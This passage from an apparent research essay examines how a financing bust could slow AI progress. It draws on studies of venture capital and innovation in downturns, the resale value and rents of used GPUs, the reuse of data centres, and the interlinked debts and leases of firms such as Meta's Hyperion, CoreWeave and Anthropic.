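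An earlier version of the paper, *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), used patents from 1976 to 2019 and found that those early-stage start-ups produced in recessions were less original, less cited and less closely related to basic science. The first version, *Financial Distancing* (2020), reported that early-stage VC activity fell by 38% in the first two months after COVID-19 reached the United States, while late-stage activity did not change dramatically. A longer crisis might well have affected late-stage companies too.

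The biggest AI developers are far past the early stage, so these findings apply most directly to small laboratories trying unusual methods. Losing those laboratories could delay a milestone that needs a new idea, but would do little to delay one that larger developers can reach by scaling up existing methods. Nobody knows beforehand which milestones will need new ideas.

Large developers also face financing risk if they raise money in stages for models they will train years later. Their investors might ask them to focus on products that earn money now.

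Most of this evidence comes from recessions, but a financing bust in AI could happen without one. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, note that the causes of large flows into venture capital are related to business cycles and the stock market but distinct from them. If investors turned against AI while the rest of the economy was healthy, they could move their money to other industries, and AI start-ups might lose more funding than start-ups usually do in a recession.

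### Where inventors went in the 1930s

When a company fails, its researchers can take their knowledge to another employer. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) uses a century of American patents to study how the Great Depression affected inventors. Because the crisis was much worse in some areas than in others, the economists could compare how patenting changed in each, a method called difference-in-differences.

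Independent inventors in the harder-hit areas filed far fewer patents, and the decline lasted. The economists attribute most of it to lost access to finance. Young and inexperienced inventors cut back most, and the decline was steeper for low-quality patents than for good ones. But innovation at large firms increased, especially among young and inexperienced inventors.

An earlier version, *Crisis Innovation*, found that inventors did not immediately leave the affected areas. Some moved into firms, which in the long run produced patents with greater impact. Inventors filed fewer patents, but the number of later citations did not noticeably change, so the missing patents were probably not very important.

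The number of patents from independent inventors plunged nationwide in the 1930s and did not recover, while firms' patents fell much less and for a shorter time, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?*. This is compatible with the increase at large firms, because difference-in-differences measures change relative to less affected areas. Large firms' patents could have fallen nationwide and still risen in the worst-hit areas relative to the others. For the same reason, the method cannot measure how much innovation the country lost in total.

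The AI equivalent would be researchers leaving a failing developer for Google or Meta. Their new employer might then reach a milestone close to its original date, if it had enough compute and wanted the same research done. The 1930s are an imperfect guide because many independent inventors needed only modest equipment, while an AI researcher who changes jobs needs access to another data centre.

Researchers can also change employers when another company buys theirs. In the industries that Brown and Petersen studied, established firms had been losing market share to newer ones for two decades. Outside the drug industry, established firms regained a little between 2000 and 2004, but much of that gain came from Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Compaq in 2002.

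In *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, Bai (2025) examined changes in local venture capital (VC) that were probably unrelated to local opportunities. More VC led start-ups to hire more people, but the jobs they created in hotter markets did not last as long. Workers in those jobs were more likely to leave VC-backed companies within two years, and those in science and engineering advanced more slowly over the next two to five years. Some of those who left may have continued in research at larger companies.

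Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that firms innovated less, and less well, where banks were in trouble. The relationship was strongest for firms that did R&D in capital-intensive industries. The damage to the country as a whole was smaller because enough R&D firms were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

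AI has less of this protection. Any company building the most advanced systems needs a lot of capital, and the few that do so depend on many of the same investors, lenders and chip suppliers. If those sources of money failed together, fewer unaffected firms would be left to continue the work.

### How a downturn slows the spread of technology

A downturn can also hold back companies that use new technology but don't develop it. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, asked why productivity grew so slowly after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. They estimated a model of the economy in which companies must pay to develop a technology and again to put it to use.

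When demand falls in such a model, new technology brings in less money, so companies spend less on developing and adopting it. They then have fewer new technologies in use when demand returns, and productivity stays low after the recession ends. The economists attribute a significant part of the fall in productivity after the Great Recession to this process. They also present data showing that technology spreads much faster in good times than in bad.

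However, productivity had already begun to slow before the recession. Anzoategui and colleagues found in the 2016 working version that changes in how much companies got out of their R&D spending were critical in that earlier period. Some slowdowns would therefore happen even with plenty of money available.

Most milestones in AI scenarios are capabilities that a developer achieves in its own laboratory, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay them directly. It would reduce the developer's revenue, though, and a developer that had lost its investors would need that revenue to pay for research. Some scenarios also give dates for economic effects, such as the automation of particular jobs. Those effects depend more directly on adoption, so a bust could delay them even if the underlying AI arrived on time.

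The model is an imperfect guide to a financing bust. Its downturn starts with a fall in demand across the economy, but a bust that only affected AI firms might leave most of their customers able to buy as much as before. The model's results also depend on its assumptions about how companies decide to invest.

### Why a cut in R&D does not give a delay in years

These studies measure R&D budgets, patents, company values and productivity, but not when projects were completed. The same funding cut can delay projects by very different amounts, depending on what each one needs.

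The median newer firm's R&D, relative to assets, was 17% lower in 2002 than in 1998. If a project needs a fixed amount of research that would take three years at the planned budget, cutting the budget by 17% throughout would stretch it to 3.6 years, a delay of about seven months. An AI milestone might instead require a training run that costs eight times what a developer can afford today. If the developer's budget doubles every year, it reaches the milestone in three years. If the budget stays flat for two years and then starts doubling again, it takes five years, even though the budget never fell.

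Most firms in these studies differed from AI developers. Researchers' salaries make up most of corporate R&D spending, as Martinsson points out, and companies avoid dismissing people they have spent years training. Many of the firms studied could presumably continue with the same staff and equipment after their budgets stopped growing. An AI developer can cut its use of rented compute faster than most companies cut staff, unless its contracts prevent it. Its next milestone may also require more compute than the last one.

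The comparisons between firms also leave the total effect uncertain. If a newer firm dismisses ten researchers and an established firm hires them, the gap between the two firms grows by twenty, but the total number of researchers employed stays the same, so an economist who looked only at the gap would overestimate the loss. If a bust forced both firms to dismiss researchers, the gap might hardly change, and the economist would underestimate the loss.

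The effects of a credit correction are the hardest to judge from this research, because the high-tech firms it covers borrowed so little. In the five years after going public, the typical high-tech firm in Brown and Petersen's sample took on new debt worth only 2% of its assets. It also invested much less in buildings and equipment than in R&D. Lenders are reluctant to finance research because they cannot seize and sell an unfinished idea.

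Brown, Martinsson and Petersen's comparison of firms in 32 countries supports the same conclusion. It found that the development of credit markets had a modest effect on investment in buildings and equipment and none on R&D. But AI research also needs data centres, so a lending freeze could slow it even at a developer with no debt of its own.

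## Whether AI data centres would be reused as the fibre was

Some parts of an AI data centre, such as its connection to the electricity grid, last a long time, as a fibre network's ducts do. But most of the cost is in equipment that ages much faster, so how much a new owner could reuse depends mainly on how long the AI chips are worth running. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the many parallel calculations that AI models require.

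### What the money buys

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for the infrastructure that supplies its power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates nearly the same split, with $30 billion of every $44 billion going to computing hardware. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that GPUs alone account for 39% of the total, according to the blog Techflie (2025).

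The table combines these shares with working lives from *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which bases them on actual practice at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

| Part | Share of cost | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | 5%, not counting the land | 25 years for power equipment; land does not wear out |
| Building and cooling | 27% | 20 years for cooling |
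| Chips | 39% | 5 to 6 years of heavy use at Jean Zay, but disputed |
| Network, storage and the rest of the servers | 29% | 9 years for storage; companies often write off the network with the servers |

The grid connection is a data centre's closest equivalent to a fibre duct. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that securing grid capacity and permits can take several years, so the buyer of a connected site avoids that wait, whatever chips it later installs.

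Buildings are less adaptable. A rack of servers in an older data centre drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool it. A modern AI rack can draw 80 to 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so many existing data centres don't suit the latest chips. Today's buildings may suit the chips of 2032 just as poorly, though a new owner who kept the original chips would avoid this problem at first.

About a third of the money spent on an AI data centre goes into things that could outlast several sets of chips, whereas the trench alone was most of the cost of a fibre network. Walsh (2026), in *The AI boom's infrastructure problem*, points out that cable can be left unused until demand catches up, but servers lose value quickly. Chips left idle for a decade, as some of the fibre was, would be close to worthless.

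### The dispute over chip life

Companies depreciate chips, spreading the cost over the years they expect to use them. Chips bought for $10 billion add $3.3 billion a year to expenses over three years but $1.7 billion a year over six, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years. Many large technology companies lengthened the assumed lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate again.

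Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks AI chips last only two to three years. He estimated that depreciating them over that period would cut the big cloud providers' reported earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, replied that its customers depreciate them over four to six years because that matches their experience. CoreWeave pointed to five-year customer contracts and resale values of 95% for older chips (Duprey, 2026, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*). All three have money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and the two companies depend on buyers and lenders who believe that chips last.

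The lowest estimate comes from Jarc, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025), who puts a chip's economic life at one to two years because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year. He argues that older chips stay in demand largely because a few AI companies use investors' money to subsidise their customers.

Physical wear doesn't seem to set the limit on reusing GPUs. Jean Zay's operators keep GPUs busy 85% to 94% of the time for five or six years, then move them to lighter work for several more. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 GPUs entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. They warn that used chips can fail more often, so they stress-tested the chips before installing them, rejected the weak ones and kept 10% more than they needed. These precautions add little expense when used chips are cheap, but one cluster is weak evidence of failure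 rates across the industry.

### Resale prices and rents

Cao and colleagues also collected resale prices from eBay. Nvidia's V100, which cost $10,000 at its release in 2018, sold for $60 by March 2026. The 40-gigabyte version of the A100, which cost $12,000 in 2020, sold for $1,900. They fitted a curve to each chip's prices:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, τ sets how long the decline takes and β sets its shape. When β is above 1, as it was for both chips, the decline speeds up with age. For the A100, τ was 61.7 months and β was 4.66, which implies that the chip kept 92% of its launch price after three years and 42% after five. The V100's curve implies that it kept 61% after three years and 18% after five.

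The early part of each curve is a guess, because the price data start only three to four years after release. Still, a slow decline followed by a steep one could explain why one side of the dispute sees chips that hold their value and the other sees chips that become worthless. The H100, released in 2022, falls between those extremes. Used ones sold for $18,500 in March 2026, a little under 60% of the 2024 price of a new one.

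Rents are more current evidence, and for most of 2026 they supported the view that chips will last. By the autumn, H100 rents had risen 35% since January and H200 rents 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but the price tracker Ornn supplied the data. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) compared advertised rents over a longer period.

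| Chips by release date | Median rent per hour, October 2024 | Median rent per hour, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Chips released between 2020 and 2023 had a higher median advertised rent when they were two years older, and only the oldest group's rent fell. These medians are rough because the mix of chips and suppliers changes from month to month, and customers often pay less than the advertised rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October suppliers were advertising H100s at a median of $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74.

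Rents for the newest chips then fell in November. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Information. Short-term rents fell much less, with Ornn's index for the B200 down 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

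Part of the fall in rents had little to do with finance. New American export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies, and they began offering it to Americans instead, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, still above the $4.55 of a year earlier. In early December several index providers still described rents as fairly stable, though their data came mostly from neoclouds, as the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News noted.

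These figures show that chips four to six years old can do work people will pay for. But Jarc's objection has some force, because investors' money was helping to pay the rents, which makes the figures weaker evidence of what would happen in a financing bust. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in the spring and gave fund-raising by OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller laboratories as one of the reasons.

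Growth in customers' spending on AI also slowed sharply in 2026 because prices fell so far, even though use soared, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Axios.

### What an hour of computing costs a new owner

A simple formula shows how far rents would have to fall before owners switched their chips off:

hourly cost = purchase price ÷ hours of use + power + upkeep

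According to Cao and colleagues, Nvidia's B200 costs about $75,000, including its share of the server. If an owner keeps it for five years and it is busy 71% of the time, the utilisation rate in Epoch AI's model of data-centre costs, it will be used for about 31,100 hours.

The chip draws about 1 kilowatt, which Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's cost model, power costs $0.21 an hour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) suggests 3% of the purchase price a year for upkeep, which is $2,250, or $0.36 per hour of use. A buyer at a distressed sale should budget the same amount, because a discounted chip costs just as much to repair.

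| Cost per hour of use | Bought new for $75,000 | Bought for $18,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $2.41 | $0.60 |
| Power | $0.21 | $0.21 |
| Upkeep | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.98 | $1.17 |

If the second owner's chip had three years left instead of five, its total cost would rise to about $1.60, still little more than half that of a new chip.

Either owner should switch the chip off only if the rent falls below the cost of power and upkeep, which is $0.57 an hour. That is about 90% below the November median rent of $5.45 for the newest chips. For an H100, the same method gives about $0.30, also roughly 90% below October's transaction price.

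If the rent fell by much less, halving to about $2.73, a first owner who had paid full price would lose money over the chip's life. Someone who had bought the chip for a quarter of that price would still earn more than twice their costs.

The example omits interest, staff and the building, so real costs are higher. The software company IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run a rack of 72 similar chips, which works out at $0.54 to $0.92 per hour of use. Falling demand would also leave chips idle for longer. If the B200 were used only half as much, upkeep would double to $0.72 per hour of use and the switch-off point would rise to $0.93. Rents would still have to fall by more than 80% to reach that point.

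At a rent of $5.45 an hour, the B200 in the example takes about two and a half years to earn back its price, not counting the cost of the building. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that short chip lives matter little because a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters. If Burry is right about chip lives, many first owners will barely recover their money even at boom-time rents.

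While grid connections are scarce and money is plentiful, the owner of an old chip may replace it long before its rent falls to $0.57, because a newer one could make better use of the same power. In a bust, fewer companies could afford replacements, so existing chips could stay in service longer.

### Steel plants and remote sites

Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, objects to the comparison with fibre. She told Transformer that railways, highways and electricity grids are infrastructure because they open up markets for everyone else. AI data centres, in her view, are production capacity, closer to very expensive steel plants, and their operators sell the product over internet infrastructure built during the last boom.

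Perez's distinction is sound, and it makes reuse less certain. A fibre carries whatever its users want to send, including services nobody had thought of when it was laid. An AI data centre has one main product, so its value to a new owner depends on demand for AI. But a steel plant also has one main product, and it can keep producing after its first owner fails. The date of an AI milestone depends on whether the machines keep running AI models, which they can do without being infrastructure in Perez's sense.

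Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, thinks many AI data centres would be hard to reuse, even for other kinds of computing. He told Transformer that their GPUs may last only three to five years and are poor at storage, backup and general computing. Companies also built many of the sites where land and power were cheap, far from the people who would use their services. A site in rural Louisiana might suit training, which can happen anywhere, but respond too slowly to customers' requests.

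Measured delays make distance look like a smaller problem. A reader who replied to the article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, and less than 100 to reach the East Coast and return. ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to produce the first piece of an answer. Moving the computer from San Francisco to Louisiana would therefore add about a tenth to the wait for someone in San Francisco, a difference most users would hardly notice.

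Live translation and voice conversation are exceptions, because people notice short pauses in speech. Van Nieuwerburgh also writes that serving models often requires sites near users, but his examples include video streaming and recommendations as well as AI agents. An extra twentieth of a second makes little difference when an agent works on a task for several minutes.

Greenstein is right that the machines are good for little besides AI, apart from some scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They would be stranded if the only demand were for training, but the same GPUs can also serve models to customers. SiliconANGLE argues that companies can extend a chip's life two to three times by moving it from training to less demanding work. The remote location may even attract another AI company that needs power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers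 choose states such as Texas for their gas supplies and lighter regulation, which let them bring gigawatts of power to one place.

### Who could buy the machines

The hyperscalers have the most cash, but they may not rush to buy. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that Microsoft is renting from fewer neoclouds and building more capacity of its own. Van Nieuwerburgh expects hyperscalers to respond to weak demand by moving work from leased data centres to their own. If the price were low enough, they would probably buy connected sites and recent chips, but not the rest.

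AI developers that still had money would have more use for the machines. Anthropic recently took over spare computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out AI chips, and United Daily News presumes that Anthropic got a good price. Transformer suggests that in a crash, a developer with enough money could buy compute for cents on the dollar and perhaps speed up its research.

Smaller companies that run AI models for customers are also possible buyers. They used to rent all their chips, but some have begun to buy their own because they could not find enough to rent, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. A bust would let them buy machines cheaply, but they would need their own money because many lenders would have withdrawn.

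Governments could exclude some bidders, as American officials did when they objected to Hutchison's part in the purchase of Global Crossing. New export rules make it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips, even through data centres abroad. With fewer bidders, prices would fall further, which would help the remaining buyers.

Most of these buyers would put customers before research. A cloud company rents to whoever pays, and a company that serves models has little research to do. Developers short of money are likely to make the same choice, renting out computing time they could have used for experiments. The Information reported in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had committed to. According to United Daily News, one broker had expected developers to do this whenever they were not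 using their clusters to train new models.

A developer with secure funding could instead move its customers to cheap older machines and keep its newest ones for research, which might bring some milestones forward if it acquired enough capacity. The share of compute going to research would then depend more on which companies still had money than on how many machines survived.

### Which work suits older, scattered machines

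Training a very large model requires splitting one calculation across many thousands of chips. The chips must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue, so a slow connection or a single failure can hold up the rest. This makes it hard to join clusters of different ages in different cities into one large machine.

Serving a model is easier to divide. A whole copy can run on one small group of chips, and any free copy can handle a customer's request. Many experiments are also independent of one another, so a researcher comparing 50 small models can train each on a different cluster.

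Cao and colleagues showed how much careful software can make up for old hardware. They gave each V100 at least one layer of Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and had it pass its results to the next chip. This needed only 3.1 gigabytes per second between chips, about 1% of what the cluster's fastest links could carry. For each dollar of purchase price, the V100s produced 0.20 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 0.13 for used H100s and 0.06 for new B200s.

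Including the cost of electricity reverses that result. On those figures, it would take about 3,000 V100s to match a server with eight B200s. The V100s would cost around $180,000 instead of $600,000, but at Epoch AI's electricity price they would use about $1.6 million of electricity a year, compared with roughly $15,000 for the B200s. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend old chips only where electricity is cheap. Their V100s did much better on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, for which about 36 could match one B200.

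A bust in the next few years would mostly release chips newer than the V100, and the efficiency gap between recent generations can be small. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) measured the dollar value of the tasks a 27-billion-parameter model completed, minus running costs, per megajoule of energy. An H100 produced $402 per megajoule and a B200 $536, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped. Using more chips for a model of this size added little value in the same tests. Eight H100s produced work worth $67.81, compared with $64.79 from one, and used more than three times the energy.

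Older chips can still train medium-sized models if a buyer can get enough matching ones in one place. A company in China recently sought 16 servers containing a total of 128 H200 chips to train and adjust a model with 300 billion parameters, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*. The company named no price, but it specified identical chips and fast connections, so servers bought singly from separate bankruptcies would have been of little use to it.

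How creditors sell a failed data centre therefore affects what the next owner can do with it. A buyer who took over a whole campus with its network intact could attempt training runs as large as the previous owner could. If creditors sold the servers in small lots, the buyers could still use the chips to serve customers and run experiments, but someone would have to build another large cluster before the next record-sized training run.

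## How the debts and contracts of AI firms depend on one another

The bankruptcy of one neocloud matters little to AI progress if another company soon takes over its machines. A takeover is less likely when many AI firms run short of money at once, and the loans and contracts behind their data centres help one firm's trouble spread to the others.

Suppose a fund makes ten loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the borrowers have nothing in common, the chance that three or more default is only about 1%. If all ten sell to the same customer and would default only if that customer left, the chance that they all default together is 5%. The fund's average loss is the same either way, but with a shared customer it could lose everything at once and have nothing left to lend.

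### What AI loans have in common

Van Nieuwerburgh writes that many large data centres have a single tenant, usually a hyperscaler, and that the hyperscalers depend on a small number of AI developers and big business customers. Projects with different owners can therefore rely on the same company. Funds run by Blue Owl own most of Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, and funds run by BlackRock own most of Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas. Each campus has its own SPV. Schmedders (2026) points out in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that when the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for both SPVs.

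The leading developers probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so the failure of one would leave plenty of other demand. But their share is rising and could become much larger within a few years.

Loans to different companies may also have the same kind of collateral, the property that a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying. If one lender seizes thousands of chips and sells them quickly, the price falls, and every other loan secured on that type of chip becomes riskier. Advait Arun, who studies infrastructure finance at the Center for Public Enterprise, drew attention to this problem in the November 2025 paper *Bubble or Nothing*, which maps the assets and debts of each type of company in the industry and how they connect. In PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026), an interview about the paper, he says companies have borrowed billions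 of dollars against chips whose value is uncertain or unstable.

Lenders also accept a customer's promise of future payments as collateral. The ECB's November review, as reported in OKDIARIO's *El BCE ve «paralelismos» entre el auge del endeudamiento por la IA*, explained that a hyperscaler commits to using a data centre and the owner borrows against the expected payments. A separate company may own the chips inside and borrow against payments from the same customer. If that customer fails, both loans lose their source of repayment.

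Circular financing creates further links. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $30 billion on the cloud company's services over five years. The cloud company borrows $20 billion to build the capacity. If the developer fails in the first year, the cloud company loses its investment and most of the promised revenue, but it still owes the $20 billion.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) added up the published terms of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised purchases, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. Most of the equity went from hyperscalers to financially weaker AI companies, and about $320 billion of the debt was associated with the companies that received equity.

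The three totals measure different things, so they shouldn't be added together, but comparing them is useful. If the recipients spent all the equity and all their associated debt on the promised purchases, they would still need another $780 billion from customers or new investors. The deals therefore depend heavily on revenue that the developers have yet to earn, and not only on money circulating among the same firms.

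Circular deals can also raise a hyperscaler's reported profits above what its ordinary business earns. When a developer's valuation rises, the hyperscaler records a gain on its stake, and the ECB found that such gains increasingly contribute to hyperscalers' profit growth. A fall in valuations would reverse those gains, and the hyperscaler's own shares might well fall too.

The ECB counted $4.5 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight American companies, nearly four times its 2025 figure, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven of the eight, including over $1 trillion of leases that have not started.

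These totals overstate what the industry as a whole will have to pay. A developer may promise to rent machines from a cloud company that has promised to buy the chips, so the totals can count the same machines twice. The payments are also spread over many years. But a company that has signed a contract it can't cancel must keep paying even if its own customers leave. Outsiders have trouble telling which lenders would suffer. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* notes that AI infrastructure loans are much harder to observe than private loans to software companies.

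### Hyperion, step by step

Blue Owl's funds paid Meta about $2.5 billion for 80% of Hyperion. Their joint venture with Meta, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet, sold $27 billion of bonds in October 2025. The project will cost around $30 billion, so debt covers about 90% of it. Meta's own leverage was 25% at the end of 2025, based on book values.

Meta is Hyperion's only tenant, and its rent will pay the bondholders. It has signed five successive four-year leases, which run from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049, when the bonds mature. Schmedders cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the project will have $1.12 available for every $1 it owes bondholders, so an 11% fall in this cash would use up the margin. A few empty floors could cause such a fall in an office building with many tenants. Because Hyperion's rent all comes from one company under contract, the thin margin matters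 less than whether Meta stays and can pay.

Meta may leave some or all of the campus whenever a lease comes up for renewal. The venture then offers whatever Meta has left for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. For example, if the minimum were $10 billion and the best offer $6 billion, Meta would pay $4 billion. This promise, called a residual value guarantee, gives the bondholders most of the security of a single 20-year lease.

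The guarantee depends on Meta's ability to pay, though. Meta would be most likely to leave when it had little use for more AI compute. If other companies were in the same position, the campus would sell for a low price, and Meta would owe the most under the guarantee when its own business might be under strain.

S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. They pay 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest will total more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, and Meta will pay it through higher rent. In return, Meta can keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet under American accounting rules, even though it will certainly have to pay one or the other. He thinks the benefit to Meta's credit rating and share price outweighs the extra interest.

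A bust in 2027 would probably not stop Hyperion. Bondholders have already lent the money, Arun says that Meta has agreed to cover any construction overruns, and Meta cannot leave until 2033 if the campus opens on time. A similar campus whose owners had not yet sold their bonds would be in much more danger.

### CoreWeave, step by step

CoreWeave rents the buildings that hold its chips and has committed to pay landlords $56 billion over about a decade. It borrows through a special-purpose vehicle, with its chips and customer contracts as collateral. Arun's paper covers more than $12 billion of these loans, much of it at 10% to 14% interest and one part at 17%.

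Customer contracts end before the loans and leases they support. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, according to company filings that Schmedders cites. Suppose CoreWeave has a five-year customer contract that starts in 2027, a loan that lasts two years longer and a ten-year lease on the building. The customer stops paying in 2032, but CoreWeave owes its lender until 2034 and its landlord until 2037. It has to find a new customer for five-year-old chips, and later the money to replace them. If rents for computing were low in 2032, the company could fail even though every customer had honored its contract.

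Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so it could do serious damage just by letting its contracts end. It is already renting from fewer neoclouds.

Nvidia offers some protection by promising to buy any of CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032. It has good reason to keep CoreWeave in business, because it sells chips to the company and is also one of its largest customers. But Nvidia would have to honour the promise when demand for AI compute was weak and it was selling fewer chips. In the example above, the promise also expires in the same year as the customer's contract, before the loan and lease end.

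Arun also doubts that CoreWeave has enough cash to meet a demand from its lenders for more collateral. He says they allow it to hold as little as $100 million. The company takes on new debt to replace old debt. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that in a long boom, firms move from debts they can repay out of income to debts they can only refinance, and finally to borrowing to pay interest. Arun thinks CoreWeave has not reached that last stage but is very close to it.

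### How Anthropic borrowed with its suppliers' help

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan through later disclosures. Anthropic borrowed none of the money for the two main parts.

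An SPV called AI XPV Platform is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs, AI chips that Google designed. The SPV will lease the chips to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments will repay the lenders, who hold the chips as collateral. Broadcom, which profits when companies install more TPUs, has guaranteed most of the debt.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
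|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold. It would then pay the A1 and A2 lenders what they were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than B lenders, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee can't account for all of that saving, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

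Five data-centre projects have borrowed another $15.2 billion. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, Google's guarantee takes effect only when the lease begins. Until then, the lenders rely on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings. If TeraWulf ran out of money during a bust before finishing them, Google would not have to replace the missing rent, though it might choose to help.

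Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute growth. Its best evidence is the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's guarantee. But The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from three neoclouds, calls capital the main bottleneck. The two views are compatible, because a neocloud without a strong guarantor pays much more to borrow than Anthropic's SPV does.

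Anthropic's experience is also weak evidence about a bust. Lenders made these commitments when they were eager to invest in AI, and Anthropic's revenue then grew to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Lenders might treat a developer with falling revenue very differently. The money they have already committed is safer. The SPV will draw it in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, for a total of around $24 billion by summer 2027.

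The guarantee moves much of the risk to Broadcom, which also depends on AI spending. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips this way by the end of 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would require almost $700 billion of debt. Broadcom guaranteed nearly nine-tenths of the debt in the first deal, but it probably could not guarantee the same share of this larger amount, even if its exposure fell as developers made their payments.

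### Could losses stay in one part of the industry?

Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the most plausible description of the market is that only some AI investments are overpriced. They see signs of a bubble in private AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They think revenue and high profit margins support much of the value of the largest listed infrastructure companies, such as Nvidia. If only some investments are overpriced, the rest of the industry might keep building when the prices of those investments fall.

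They propose testing each part of the industry separately. One measure compares an asset's price P with F, its estimated value based on future cash flows:

residual exuberance = ln P − ln F

A high result suggests a bubble, especially if it keeps rising, but it may also mean that the estimate of F left out something valuable. Wang and Chen would therefore combine it with statistical tests for explosive price growth, measures of investors' enthusiasm and calculations of whether capex will pay for itself. They have designed this research but not completed it, and they base their conclusion on existing evidence.

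Circular financing makes F hard to estimate for one part of the industry at a time, because some of a firm's revenue, though real, might last only as long as the boom in its customers' shares. Suppose a chipmaker trades at $150 billion and its expected cash flows are worth $100 billion (F). Its residual exuberance is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If a third of those cash flows would come from customers spending investors' money, and the investors left, F would fall to $67 billion and residual exuberance would double to 0.81.

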